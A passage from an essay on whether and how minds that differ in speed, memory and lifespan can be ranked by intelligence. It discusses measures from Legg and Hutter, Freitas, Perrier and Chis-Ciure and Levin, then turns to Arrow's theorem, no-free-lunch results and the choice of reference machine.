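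Learning quickly does count when speed is measured in turns. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that soon finds a way to earn 0.9 per turn with one that explores for 80 turns, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1.0 per turn. After 100 turns the first has 90 and the explorer has 36. The explorer catches up at turn 640 and leads from then on.

Which of them is better depends on how much later rewards count. A common solution is to discount them, for example by 5% per turn, so that a reward 100 turns away counts for less than 1% as much as an immediate one. Legg and Hutter reject this because any fixed discount makes an agent short-sighted on some task. For example, looking five moves ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess. Instead, they cap the total reward at 1 and let each environment spread it over time differently.

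This gives the long-lived copy a small advantage. At one turn per second, the human, the fast copy and the slow copy would each take about 2.5 billion turns before dying, while the long-lived copy would take about 3.2 trillion. Some environments with small but nonzero weights give no reward until turn one trillion, and only the long-lived copy would receive any from them.

Memory raises a score when it leads to better choices. The basic table-keeping program does badly at the alternation game because it doesn't connect its current choice with its previous one. Legg and Hutter show that a version that remembers the last two turns can learn to alternate and should score higher overall. The large-memory copy should outscore the human for the same reason.

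### An ideal agent with unlimited computation

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had described earlier. At each turn, AIXI considers every computable environment and works out how likely each one is, given the environment's complexity and everything that has happened so far. It then considers every possible future and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI in full, and even a tiny part of the calculation is enormous. With two possible actions and two possible responses per turn, looking 30 turns ahead means considering 4³⁰ (about 1.15 × 10¹⁸) sequences.

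Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, object that two agents that behave identically get the same score, even if one needs infinitely more computation and so would never act.

Legg and Hutter deliberately left limits on time and memory out of their definition. They knew of definitions that include them, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil's, which requires an intelligent system to make the best use of limited resources, "including time". They argued that such limits are "either superfluous, or wrong". If the limits are unavoidable, every real agent is already subject to them. If they are avoidable, and somebody discovers a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They added that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent than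 the person just because its brain was smaller.

The rat example is a good argument against dividing by brain size, but not against counting time. A limit on thinking speed affects an agent's success only if the environment continues while the agent thinks. Real environments do, but those in the formula pause until the agent acts. So the limits aren't superfluous unless the formula's environments are changed to continue too.

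*Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (Leuenberger, 2017) summarises an alternative framework by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, called *space-time-embedded intelligence*, in which the agent is part of the world it acts in. The framework drops the assumptions that an agent has perfect memory, has enormous computing power and can't modify itself.

### Penalties, budgets and hyperactive agents

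Any practical test of intelligence has to limit time in some way. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, generated random programs in a language with eight commands and used them as environments. Shorter programs came up more often, so simple environments counted for more. Some random programs never finish, so Legg and Veness allowed each environment 1,000 steps of computation per turn and discarded those that needed more. They also estimated scores for trials of different lengths, because an agent that learns slowly can do better in a longer trial. They measured trial length in turns, and the score does not account for how long the agent thinks.

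Schaul and colleagues compared two ways to include an agent's thinking time in a measure of intelligence. One is to let the agent take as long as it likes and lower its score according to the time it uses. The other is to give every agent the same fixed amount of time.

They call the first method seriously flawed because "hyperactive" agents can exploit it. Suppose the score is average reward divided by time. A careful player who averages a reward of 0.9 in ten-second games scores 0.09 per second. A program that presses buttons at random might average 0.01 in games lasting a thousandth of a second, which is 10 per second. It would score over a hundred times as much as the careful player without having learned anything.

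A fixed budget can have the same problem if the tester adds up the rewards. In 100 seconds the careful player finishes ten games and earns 9, while the random program finishes 100,000 games and earns 1,000. Schaul and colleagues therefore use the average reward per game, which is 0.9 for the careful player and 0.01 for the random program.

They also split the budget into a learning phase and an evaluation phase, and only the second counts. The agent decides when to switch and can't switch back. Without a learning phase, an agent might be too cautious to explore. But a test that rewarded improvement would encourage agents to play badly at first on purpose. The environment restarts at the switch, since an agent could otherwise wait until it was about to win, switch, and stop playing.

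How well the fast copy does depends on the unit of time. Schaul and colleagues suggest counting time in a unit that doesn't depend on the hardware, such as processor instructions. If each copy were limited to a million steps, the fast, ordinary and slow copies would do equally well. Such a test measures quality of thought almost directly, but it works only when somebody can count the steps, as with programs or copies of one mind.

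If the budget is in seconds, the fast copy has a large advantage. Schaul and colleagues also prefer environments that don't wait, where an agent that hasn't decided passes its turn. If each turn lasted one second, the slow copy would pass about ten million times while making a single ten-second choice.

They count the environment's computing time too, as part of its complexity:

complexity = length of program + log₂(running time)

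An environment with a 20-bit program that runs for about a million steps has a complexity of 40, with 20 bits for the program's length and 20 for its running time, because a million is about 2²⁰. Doubling the running time adds only one bit, so program length matters far more than running time. Hernández-Orallo had already used a measure of this kind, devised by the computer scientist Leonid Levin, to set the difficulty of letter puzzles in an intelligence test called the C-Test. Legg and Hutter report that the sequence "a, d, g, j, …", whose next letter is "m", has a complexity of 9, while a harder sequence has 14.

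### A test for any speed

In *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone*, Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2012) complain that most tests in use either have no mathematical basis or can't be applied to every kind of system, and often both. *Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) had proposed a test intended to fix this by working for any system, however slow or fast. The tester can stop the test at any time and still get a score, which becomes more accurate the longer the test runs.

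The test starts with simple environments and short sessions. It moves on to more complex environments when the examinee does well and back to simpler ones when the examinee does badly. The sessions gradually get longer, which gives slow examinees a chance. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also suggested balancing the rewards so that random behaviour earns zero on average. This takes away much of the benefit of being hyperactive, because many random actions still earn about zero.

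If the tester stopped after an hour, the slow copy would have experienced only 3.6 milliseconds and would score about zero. To give it a subjective hour, the tester would have to continue for 114 years. So the test can in principle measure a mind of any speed, but a low score from a short session may show only that the mind is slow.

It may not even show that, because a mind can think quickly and answer slowly. In *On the universality of cognitive tests*, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013) give the example of the physicist Stephen Hawking, who had lost the ability to speak and communicated through assistants and a speech machine. They argue that his slow and limited output was no reason to deny his intelligence, although conventional tests would have handicapped him severely. A test that doesn't wait for slow answers would also handicap such a mind.

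### The trial with people and a learning program

The team tried a version of the test on people and on a program (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues, *Comparing humans and AI agents*, 2011). The program used *Q-learning*, a standard method that keeps a table of how much reward each action is likely to lead to in each situation and corrects it after every turn. Each examinee moved around a space of a few cells, where one object left good rewards and another left bad ones, and had to work out how the objects moved.

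The people and the program scored about the same. In any ordinary sense the people were far more intelligent, since they could also read, plan a holiday and explain what they were doing. So either the test didn't measure most of what makes people intelligent, or universal intelligence isn't what people ordinarily mean by "intelligence".

The similar results are certainly due in part to the test. In a space with only a few cells, there isn't much to learn beyond which moves earn rewards, which is what Q-learning records. People had little chance to use language or their knowledge of the world. A longer test with richer environments would probably show a clearer difference between people and the program.

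But the formula itself gives the most weight to simple environments, so a test that follows it closely will contain many of them. Legg and Hutter had already raised the possibility that people might score no higher than some learning programs, since the human brain is specialised for information from human senses. Someone who trusts the formula could therefore accept the result. That seems hard when the program is little more than a table, and it would mean giving up much of the formula's original appeal, that it captured what experts already meant by intelligence.

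### Bits per second per kilogram

Other measures ask how much a system does with what it uses. In *Xenopsychology*, an article about how extraterrestrials might think, Freitas (1984) defined the *sentience quotient* as

SQ = log₁₀(*I* ÷ *M*)

where *I* is the number of bits a brain processes per second and *M* is its mass in kilograms. Each extra point means ten times as many bits per second per kilogram.

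The lowest possible value is about −70, for a single neuron with the mass of the universe that takes the age of the universe to process one bit. The highest is about +50, a limit the physicist Hans Bremermann derived from quantum mechanics. Freitas estimates that a human neuron processes 1,000 to 3,000 bits per second and has a mass of 10⁻¹⁰ kilograms, which gives a value of about +13. A Venus flytrap gets about +1 and most plants about −2. Among computers of the time, the Apple II gets +5 and the Cray-1 supercomputer gets +9.

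The quotient rises with speed but doesn't measure quality of thought. Honeybees score within a few points of people because their neurons are similar, and dividing by mass removes people's advantage of having more neurons. Freitas says the quotient shows only a brain's maximum potential, and that a badly programmed or very small brain with a high quotient could still be very stupid. Conversely, the slow copy, with the human's mass and a millionth of the speed, gets +7, less than a Cray-1, although it can do everything the human can if it has enough time. Freitas also suspects that messages between minds ten or more points apart can't mean much. The fast copy gets +16, nine points above the slow copy, but the two think in exactly the same way and could understand each other's letters perfectly.

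The human score also depends on which information and how much of the body's mass the calculation includes. *Xenology*, Freitas's earlier manuscript, gives a 70-kilogram man at least 10¹² bits per second, for a quotient of about +10. Human behaviour carries far less information. A player who identifies one of a million things in Twenty Questions has received 20 bits, and people manage only about 10 bits per second across many kinds of task. That rate and a brain mass of 1.4 kilograms give a quotient of +0.9, slightly below the Venus flytrap's.

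### Energy

Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, divides by power instead of mass:

watts per intelligence = power ÷ intelligence score

A lower value is better. The score can be universal intelligence or, more practically, a weighted total over a finite list of tasks. Perrier compares the same program on three kinds of hardware. An ordinary processor wastes the most energy moving data, a graphics processor wastes less, and a chip modelled on the brain, which updates only its active parts, is assumed to waste the least.

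Perrier also derives a minimum power for any level of intelligence. By *Landauer's principle*, erasing one bit of information releases at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat at body temperature. The derivation also assumes that a system's intelligence is at most proportional to the number of bits it irreversibly erases or overwrites, because planning means merging or discarding possible futures.

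That assumption is doubtful. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer with enough extra memory can in principle do any calculation while erasing almost nothing. Such a computer would give the same answers as an ordinary one, but Perrier's assumption would put its intelligence near zero. Perrier acknowledges that it is unclear how far the assumption applies.

The choice between watts and joules matters more for the copies. A human brain uses about 20 watts. If every step of thought takes the same energy, the fast copy needs 20,000 watts and the slow copy needs 20 millionths of a watt. On tasks with no deadline, the brain and both copies get the same score, so the slow copy has the lowest watts per intelligence. But watts measure energy per second, and the slow copy needs a million times as many seconds as the brain. In joules, all three use the same energy to finish a task, and each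 uses about 14,000 kilowatt-hours over its life.

The slow copy would also rank higher on energy efficiency if it were slow because it was cold. Under Dyson's assumptions from the earlier discussion of cold minds, a mind a million times colder than a human body would use a millionth of the energy per thought.

*Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (Fagan, 2026) defines intelligence as the goal-directed work an agent produces per nat (about 1.44 bits) of information it irreversibly processes. Work includes later effects, so if an agent flips a switch that starts a large machine, the machine's work counts. Fagan subtracts what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, so an agent gets no credit for an avalanche it didn't start.

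This subtraction is sensible, but the measure still depends heavily on what the agent controls. An engineer who decides to open a dam has a huge effect if the switch is connected and almost none if somebody has cut the wire, though the thinking is the same in both cases. Fagan's ratio seems to measure how much power over the world an agent gets from its thinking, which is useful to know but isn't the same as how well it thinks.

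### Comparison with blind search

Another approach is to compare a mind with brute force, which requires no thought. *Efficiency Theory* (2011) proposes dividing the steps, memory or messages a method uses by what brute force would need. By this standard, the method for multiplying two-digit numbers in the previous section uses about 1% of the memory of the full table.

Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, turn the comparison into a score for living things:

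search efficiency = log₁₀(cost of blind search ÷ cost of the agent's search)

A score of 0 means the agent does no better than chance, and each extra point means it is ten times more efficient. Efficiency can be measured by the time, energy or steps the agent uses.

The simplest example is an amoeba that follows a chemical trail to food 100 micrometres away, about ten times its own length. The amoeba takes about 100 seconds, while wandering at random would take about 17,500. Its score is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between those times, or about 2.2.

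Their other example is a flatworm. Barium chloride destroys its head, but in 37 days the worm can grow a new one that tolerates the chemical. About 2,700 of its genes change their activity. Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that the worm needs to find the right combination of ten of these genes, out of about 5.6 × 10²⁷ possible combinations. If 100,000 cells each tried a new combination every 30 hours, they would need about 1.9 × 10²⁰ years to try them all, which gives the worm a score of about 21.

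The flatworm and the amoeba are solving different problems, so the difference in their scores doesn't make the flatworm 19 orders of magnitude more intelligent. The score also depends on what the researcher imagines the blind search to be. If the researcher assumed that the worm needed the right combination of five genes instead of ten, the same calculation would give a score of 8.6, even though the worm and its recovery would be the same. Chis-Ciure and Levin accept that the score is only as good as the blind search behind it, but argue that it at least forces researchers to state their assumptions. That is an advantage, but a gene-by-gene search may be a poor comparison, since evolution may have given the worm ready-made responses to stress that change many genes at once.

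The measure works better on the switch puzzle, where the alternatives are clear. For 60 switches, trying every combination takes about five trillion times as many steps as elimination, so elimination scores 12.7. Trying every combination scores about 0, however fast the mind is. Chis-Ciure and Levin require the blind search to use the same moves as the agent, with the same resources per move, so a thousand-fold speedup shortens both searches equally and leaves the score unchanged.

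Search efficiency therefore rises with a better method and doesn't depend on speed, so it comes close to measuring quality of thought. But it can compare minds only on the same problem. With 70 switches, elimination scores 15.5, even though the method is no better than before.

### The five minds under each measure

The table ranks the five imagined minds from the first section. It assumes that every brain weighs the same and uses the same energy per step of thought, and that the large-memory copy needs fewer steps to reach a good answer. Universal intelligence is measured over each mind's whole life. For the other measures, each mind takes the test at a subjective age of 30, so the long-lived copy has not yet benefited from its longer life.

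| Measure | Unit that matters | Order, best first | Further assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | Turns | Long-lived and large-memory (order unknown); then human, fast and slow equal | The environment waits, and rewards stop at death |
| Test with a fixed number of steps | Steps | Large-memory; then the other four equal | Somebody can count the steps |
| Test lasting one hour | Seconds | Fast and large-memory (order depends on the tasks); then human and long-lived equal; then slow | The environment doesn't wait |
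| Sentience quotient | Seconds and kilograms | Fast (+16); then human, long-lived and large-memory equal (+13); then slow (+7) | Extra memory doesn't change the bits processed per second |
| Watts per intelligence | Watts | Slow; then large-memory; then human and long-lived equal; then fast | No task has a deadline |
| Energy per finished task | Joules | Large-memory; then the other four equal | No task has a deadline |
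| Goal-directed work per nat | Nats | Large-memory; then the other four equal | All five have the same goals and the same control over the world |
| Search efficiency | Steps, compared with blind search | Large-memory; then the other four equal | The blind search runs at the mind's own speed |

The slow copy ranks last when the unit is seconds and first when it is watts, although the mind is the same in both rows. The fast copy's ranks are the reverse, and the two copies tie when the unit is steps, joules or nats. The large-memory copy never ranks below the human, partly because the table counts no extra energy or brain weight for its larger memory. If storing and searching 1,000 items took much more energy or a much heavier brain, that copy could rank below the human in several rows.

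The length of a test can matter as much as the unit. In a clock test that lasted 100,000 years, the long-lived copy would have the most time to learn, and the slow copy would have about five weeks of thought. Mass can also reverse a ranking. If the fast copy ran on a 1.4-tonne computer instead of a 1.4-kilogram brain, its sentience quotient would fall from +16 to +13, the same as the human's, without any change in what it could think or how quickly.

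## Whether different minds can be placed on one scale

The slow copy went from last place to first when the unit of measurement changed from seconds to watts. If one unit were right, we could ignore the others. Whether any unit is right depends partly on what intelligence is, and partly on a mathematical problem that arises even when everyone agrees on that.

### Realism and pluralism

*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) describes two families of views. Realists about intelligence claim that a single computational process constitutes intelligence in all systems, that scientists can discover this process, and that they can rank systems by how closely those systems approximate it. Pluralists deny all three claims. They think that intelligence is many processes with no common measure, that these processes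 can't be understood apart from the surroundings they developed in, and that ranking different kinds of system by intelligence is impossible or meaningless.

Pluralists give the example of the desert ant, which finds its way home by tracking how far and in which direction it has walked. This method works well on featureless ground but poorly in a forest, where obstacles block the way and landmarks are more useful. Pluralists conclude that no method of navigation is best everywhere. Realists answer that an ant and a hiker use different methods to solve the same problem, which is finding a good route with limited information. Pluralists reply that observers impose the label "route planning", and that ants and people have different problems because they are different agents.

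That reply seems to go too far. Whether an ant gets home doesn't depend on anyone's choice of labels, and a researcher could race a robot against the ant to the nest. But the winner might well depend on whether they raced in a desert or a forest.

Pluralists also struggle to explain what the word "intelligence" is for. If every successful way of coping with an environment counts, then every surviving species is intelligent, and Oldenburg and colleagues accept that the word no longer distinguishes anything. They suggest that pluralists would do better to ask how dangerous a system is to other agents, how efficient it is in its surroundings, or how innovative it is compared with others. Comparing systems is also difficult, because if we may judge a system only by the demands of its own body and surroundings, we can compare it only with itself.

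Realism doesn't guarantee a single ranking either. Oldenburg and colleagues point out that there could be one best way of turning computing resources into performance without a single order for all systems, because different systems might be best under different limits. The five imagined minds, for example, all use the same methods, so there is no reason to think that they have different kinds of intelligence. Yet neither the fast copy nor the large-memory copy dominates the other.

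### The case against a linear scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel think of general intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. To reduce this to a number, someone would have to list the kinds of task, decide how much each one counts, measure performance on all of them and combine the results. They argue that nobody can do this without making arbitrary choices. If one model gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, another model that is about equally plausible will give it a very different score.

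Using people as the standard doesn't solve the problem. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that humans also succeed only in a narrow range of environments. Almost all our plans would fail in the deep sea or interstellar space, and we can't detect electrical fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in our heads. Apes presumably have general intelligence despite being bad at spelling, and it isn't obvious why our abilities should be the standard instead of theirs.

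The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept because intelligence has many dimensions. If it had only one, he argues, we should be able to rank animals as different as an octopus, a parrot and a gorilla, but we have no evidence that such an order exists. He says a squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, far more than a person could, although its mind is dim in other ways. A post in The New Atlantis supports this view, adding that dogs are better than chimpanzees at reading human gestures and tones of voice, while crows are better than dogs at using tools.

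These examples show that no animal is best at everything, but comparisons could still be meaningful. People can call one city more expensive than another even if its bread is cheaper, because they roughly agree on what a household buys and therefore on how much the price of bread should count. It is harder to say whether anything similar could determine how much each mental task should count.

### Two scores and their weights

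Suppose a tester scores three of the imagined minds out of 10 on urgent tasks and on recall tasks. The table shows three ways of combining these invented scores.

| Mind | Urgent tasks | Recall tasks | Average, equal weights | Average, weights 0.3 and 0.7 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast copy | 9 | 3 | 6.0 | 4.8 | 27 |
| Large-memory copy | 4 | 7 | 5.5 | 6.1 | 28 |
| Ordinary human | 4 | 3 | 3.5 | 3.3 | 12 |

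With equal weights, the fast copy leads. If urgent tasks have a weight of 0.3 and recall tasks 0.7, the large-memory copy leads. If urgent tasks have weight *w* and recall tasks have weight 1 − *w*, the fast copy scores 3 + 6*w* and the large-memory copy scores 7 − 3*w*. These scores are equal when *w* is 4/9, or about 0.44, so the ranking depends on whether the tester sets *w* above or below that value.

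Even after agreeing on weights, the tester has to choose how to combine the scores. Chilson and Schwitzgebel mention that a formula might give a low total to a system that was incompetent at something important, however good it was at everything else. Multiplying the scores does this, since a zero for either kind of task makes the product zero. Multiplying also puts the large-memory copy ahead, by 28 to 27, although both kinds of task still count equally.

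The choice of units can also change the ranking. Suppose the scores for urgent tasks count the puzzle steps, in thousands, that each mind can complete before the deadline. The tester could just as reasonably record the size of the largest puzzle each mind can finish. If the number of steps grows with the square of the puzzle's size, the fast copy's 9 becomes a 3 and the large-memory copy's 4 becomes a 2. With equal weights, their averages are then 3 and 4.5, so the large-memory copy leads again, although none of these changes affects what either copy can do.

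### What a vague scale can still order

The ordinary human comes last under every method in the table. Both copies dominate the human, so no choice of positive weights can reverse the order, as with GPT-5 and GPT-4. The objection about weights doesn't apply to such cases.

Dominance becomes rare as the list of tasks gets longer. If two minds are equally likely to win each of *n* unrelated tasks, and there are no ties, the chance that one of them wins every task is 1 in 2ⁿ⁻¹, which is 1 in 2 for two tasks and 1 in 512 for ten. Dominance is more common when minds that do well on one task tend to do well on others, as test scores suggest people do.

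A vague scale can also rank two minds when neither dominates the other. A person doesn't dominate a thermostat, because the thermostat is better at keeping a room at 20 degrees. Suppose the person scores 5 on each of ten tasks, while the thermostat scores 9 on temperature control and 0 on the other nine. The person's weighted average is always 5, so the thermostat leads only if temperature control gets more than 5/9 of the total weight. Hardly anyone would defend a measure of intelligence that gave it that much. The person therefore ranks higher on any plausible weighting, much as some men are clearly bald even though nobody can say exactly how many hairs a bald man may have.

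Chilson and Schwitzgebel concede something similar when they say that chess machines and self-driving cars are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure of narrowness. Their Model Y is easy to find for two minds with mixed strengths, but not for a thermostat and a person. So their argument is good evidence against a precise scale, but weaker evidence against a rough one that leaves many pairs unranked.

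The same reply works against Kelly. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Such a machine would be better than people at every intellectual activity, so we could rank it above them without weighting the activities. Bostrom defines superintelligence as greatly exceeding human performance in virtually all domains of interest. His definition is slightly looser, because someone has to decide which domains are of interest and how many exceptions "virtually" allows.

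Kelly doubts that any one system will meet such a standard. He says machines as a group can outrun, outlift and outcut people, but no single machine beats an average person at everything physical, and he expects the same of artificial minds. This prediction can be true or false only if "smarter than humans", in the sense of dominating them, has a meaning.

### A cycle among three minds

One way to avoid choosing weights is to rank the minds on each task and then compare them two at a time. The mind that does better on more tasks wins. This needs no common unit because the margins don't matter, but the results may not form a ranking.

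| Task | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply as many pairs of three-digit numbers as possible in one minute | Fast copy | Large-memory copy | Long-lived copy |
| Describe how a village changed over 70 years | Large-memory copy | Long-lived copy | Fast copy |
| Add up as many columns of figures as possible in a lifetime, with ties going to whoever finishes first | Long-lived copy | Fast copy | Large-memory copy |

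In the multiplication task, the fast copy has almost 17 hours of subjective time (assuming it can write as fast as it thinks), and the large-memory copy saves time by not having to write anything down. In the village task, the large-memory copy remembers everything it saw, the long-lived copy has forgotten much of it, and the fast copy dies after 29 days. In the adding task, the long-lived copy can continue for 100,000 years. The other two each have 80 subjective years, but the fast copy finishes within a month.

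The fast copy beats the large-memory copy at multiplying and adding. The large-memory copy beats the long-lived copy at multiplying and describing the village. So the fast copy should rank above the long-lived copy, but the long-lived copy beats it on two of the three tasks. The ranking is circular, so whichever copy is called the most intelligent, another beats it on two tasks. In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet described the same problem in elections.

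Cycles also occur with real systems. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) reports one among three older language models, which were ranked by the accuracy, speed and brevity of their answers to questions on formal logic.

| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

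GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Gordienko and colleagues searched for cycles like this one in the test's 57 subjects and found them in 51.

### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every way of combining rankings has some fault. *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, states the theorem's five conditions in terms of voters who rank candidates. The theorem applies here with tasks in place of voters and minds in place of candidates.

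- *Unrestricted domain*: the method works for any combination of rankings that the tasks might produce.
- *Social ordering*: the result is always a ranking of all the minds, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- *Weak Pareto*: if one mind beats another on every task, it ranks higher.
- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no single task whose winner in each pair always ranks higher overall, whatever happens on the other tasks.
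- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the order of two minds depends only on how each task ranks those two.

Arrow's theorem states that with more than two minds and a finite number of tasks, no method satisfies all five conditions. Majority voting fails the second condition, as the cycle shows. Ranking the minds by chess alone satisfies that condition but makes chess a dictator.

Averaging each mind's places across several measures violates independence, because adding another mind can reverse the order of two already ranked. Gordienko and colleagues ranked 15 models this way on high school world history, and Claude 3 Opus ranked above GPT-3.5. When they added a sixteenth model, Llama 2, the two swapped places, although neither had changed. Llama 2 was the least accurate model, so the others kept their places for accuracy. But it was slower than GPT-3.5 and faster than Claude 3 Opus,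 so of those two, only Claude moved down the speed ranking. The researchers found swaps of this kind in 44 of the 57 subjects.

Another way to avoid Arrow's theorem is to use more information than rankings contain. Arrow used only rankings because he thought the strengths of different people's preferences couldn't be meaningfully compared. A weighted total uses the sizes of the scores, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. But someone still has to choose the weights, for example by deciding how many seconds saved make up for one forgotten name.

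#### When majority voting works

Another option is to relax the first condition, because real tasks may never produce the troublesome combinations of rankings. Rankings are *single-peaked* if the minds can be arranged in a line such that, on every task, performance gets worse in both directions from the best mind. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting then always gives a ranking if the number of voters is odd.

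Minds that differ only in speed might fit this description. From slowest to fastest, they are the slow copy, the human and the fast copy. The fast copy is best at catching a falling glass, the human is second and the slow copy is last. For watching an ocean widen, the order is reversed. The human is best at raising a child, and it doesn't matter which copy comes second. Majority voting on any odd number of such tasks can't produce a cycle, but the ranking still depends on which tasks are included. The winner is whichever mind suits the middle task when the tasks are ordered by ideal pace, so the fast copy wins if a tester includes mostly urgent tasks.

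If the minds also differ in memory and lifespan, there may be no way to order them on a line so that every task is single-peaked. On a single-peaked task, the middle one of any three minds never comes last. In the cycle above, each of the three copies comes last on one task, so none can be in the middle. Morreau (2014), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, leaves a version of this proof as an exercise.

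Gordienko and colleagues tested how often real results are single-peaked, using sets of three to five models and three measures of performance. When all three measured accuracy in slightly different ways, almost every set of rankings was single-peaked, and majority voting practically always gave a ranking. When the three measured accuracy, time and length, only 40% were single-peaked, and majority voting gave a ranking in 81% of cases. So the assumption that makes ranking safe is well supported when the tests all measure much the same thing, but it is much less reliable when speed is one of several competing criteria, as it is with very different minds.

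### No free lunch

A tester can't avoid choosing tasks by including all of them equally. According to the *no-free-lunch theorems*, roughly, all methods do equally well on average if every possible problem counts equally. David Wolpert proved a version for learning in 1996, and he and William Macready proved one for search in 1997.

A small example is predicting the weather over three days, each either dry or wet. After seeing the first day, a forecaster predicts the second, and after seeing the second, predicts the third. There are eight possible sequences, with two predictions for each, so there are 16 predictions in all. A forecaster who always predicts that tomorrow will be like today gets 8 of them right. So does one who always predicts the opposite, and so does one who always says "dry". No forecaster can do better, because after any past weather, half of the remaining sequences continue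 with a dry day and half with a wet one.

The theorem for search implies that, if all problems count equally, speed and memory help the imagined minds but quality of thought doesn't. Suppose a prize is equally likely to be in any of 100 boxes. Anyone who opens ten different boxes has a 10% chance of finding it, whatever order they choose, so a clever method doesn't help. But a mind that can open all 100 boxes before the deadline is certain to find the prize. Memory helps too, since the theorem only compares searchers that never open the same box twice. Someone who forgot which boxes they had opened, and picked at random each time, would have only a 63% chance after 100 tries.

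To make methods matter again, the tester has to use only problems that have some pattern, or at least give those problems more weight. The forecaster who expects tomorrow to be like today does better wherever weather tends to last. This restriction is easy to defend for our own world, where all of science depends on patterns that continue, although David Hume argued that we can't prove they will continue without assuming it. But the tester also has to know which patterns the world contains. If dry and wet days strictly alternated, the weather would be just as regular, but a forecaster who expected each day to differ from the last would always be right. A mind that was better in our world might therefore be worse in another.

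Kelly applies the idea less formally, saying that no mind can optimise every dimension, so a mind that does everything will lose to specialists. A blog post, *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, replies that only the skills needed to predict and influence the actual world matter, and that a mind could be far better than people at all of those while being worse at others. It argues that human brains have plenty of room for improvement because they had to save energy, fit through the birth canal and cope with life in social groups. Restricting the comparison to relevant skills is a good answer to Kelly, because the no-free-lunch theorems concern averages over all possible problems and don't prevent one mind from dominating another on the problems that actually arise. But the post admits that we don't know very well which skills are relevant, so for many skills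 it remains undecided whether they should count.

### The choice of reference machine

Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence gives more weight to environments with short programs, which seems less arbitrary than somebody's opinion about which tasks matter. But a program's length depends on its language, which is determined by the *reference machine*, the universal Turing machine that runs the program.

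In the earlier example with two games, the alternation game had a 3-bit program and the slide game had a 5-bit one. An agent that alternated but never climbed the slide scored 0.0322, and one that climbed but never alternated scored 0.0052. In a language that swapped the two program lengths, the same agents would score 0.0117 and 0.0208, reversing their ranking. The agent that did both well would come first in either language, because it dominates the other two.

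Changing the programming language adds at most a fixed number of bits to any program, since a programmer can always include a translator. This constant hardly matters in many uses of Kolmogorov complexity, but here each added bit halves an environment's weight, so a 20-bit translator could change the weight by a factor of about a million.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that an agent's score can depend almost entirely on the measure's reference machine. AIXI, the ideal agent with unlimited computation, gets the highest possible score only if it uses the same reference machine as the measure. Suppose AIXI is built for one machine, and an environment looks only at an agent's first action. If that action is the one AIXI would choose, the agent never gets any reward afterwards, and if it is any other action, the agent gets full reward forever.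 Some reference machine gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight. On that machine, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999. The paper also proves that any agent a computer could imitate, including one that does nothing, gets nearly the highest score on some reference machine.

The obvious restriction is to allow only natural reference machines. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to weight machines by how easily they simulate one another, but found that this gives no stable set of weights. Requiring a short translator to and from some standard machine still leaves the problem of choosing the standard. In practice, testers could agree on an everyday programming language, which would exclude the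 most extreme cases. They would still have to justify their choice, because a language with a chess library would give chess much more weight.

#### Dominance over all computable environments

Dominance doesn't require weights, but Leike and Hutter showed that no agent dominates another if the list includes every computable environment. If a rival dominated some agent, the two would have to choose differently at some point, because otherwise they would get the same rewards everywhere. But some computable environment leads both of them to that point, then gives the agent full reward forever for its choice and the rival nothing. So the rival doesn't dominate the agent. The same argument works for every agent, including one that always presses the same button.

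The large-memory copy doesn't dominate the human over all computable environments, because some of them reward forgetting. It dominated in the table above only because the two kinds of task listed there were sensible ones. The fast copy and the human tie, since they make the same choices and these environments don't advance until the agent answers.

Hutter had earlier proved that no agent dominates AIXI, but this turned out to be true of every agent, so it does not set AIXI apart. The result is also a poor guide to performance in the real world. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, because a system designed for driving starts with knowledge of our roads, even though it would do worse in environments unrelated to driving.

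A different restriction is to include only environments in which an agent can always recover from its mistakes. Leike and Hutter point out that in one class of such environments, an agent that plans far enough ahead will eventually perform as well as possible, even if its initial assumptions were bad. This restriction is reasonable for a game that players can restart, but hard to justify for life in general, where some mistakes are fatal. The guarantee also sets no limit on how long learning takes, so a mind that learned in ten rounds and one that needed ten million could both meet it, though most people would want a measure of intelligence to tell them apart.

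### Environments as voters

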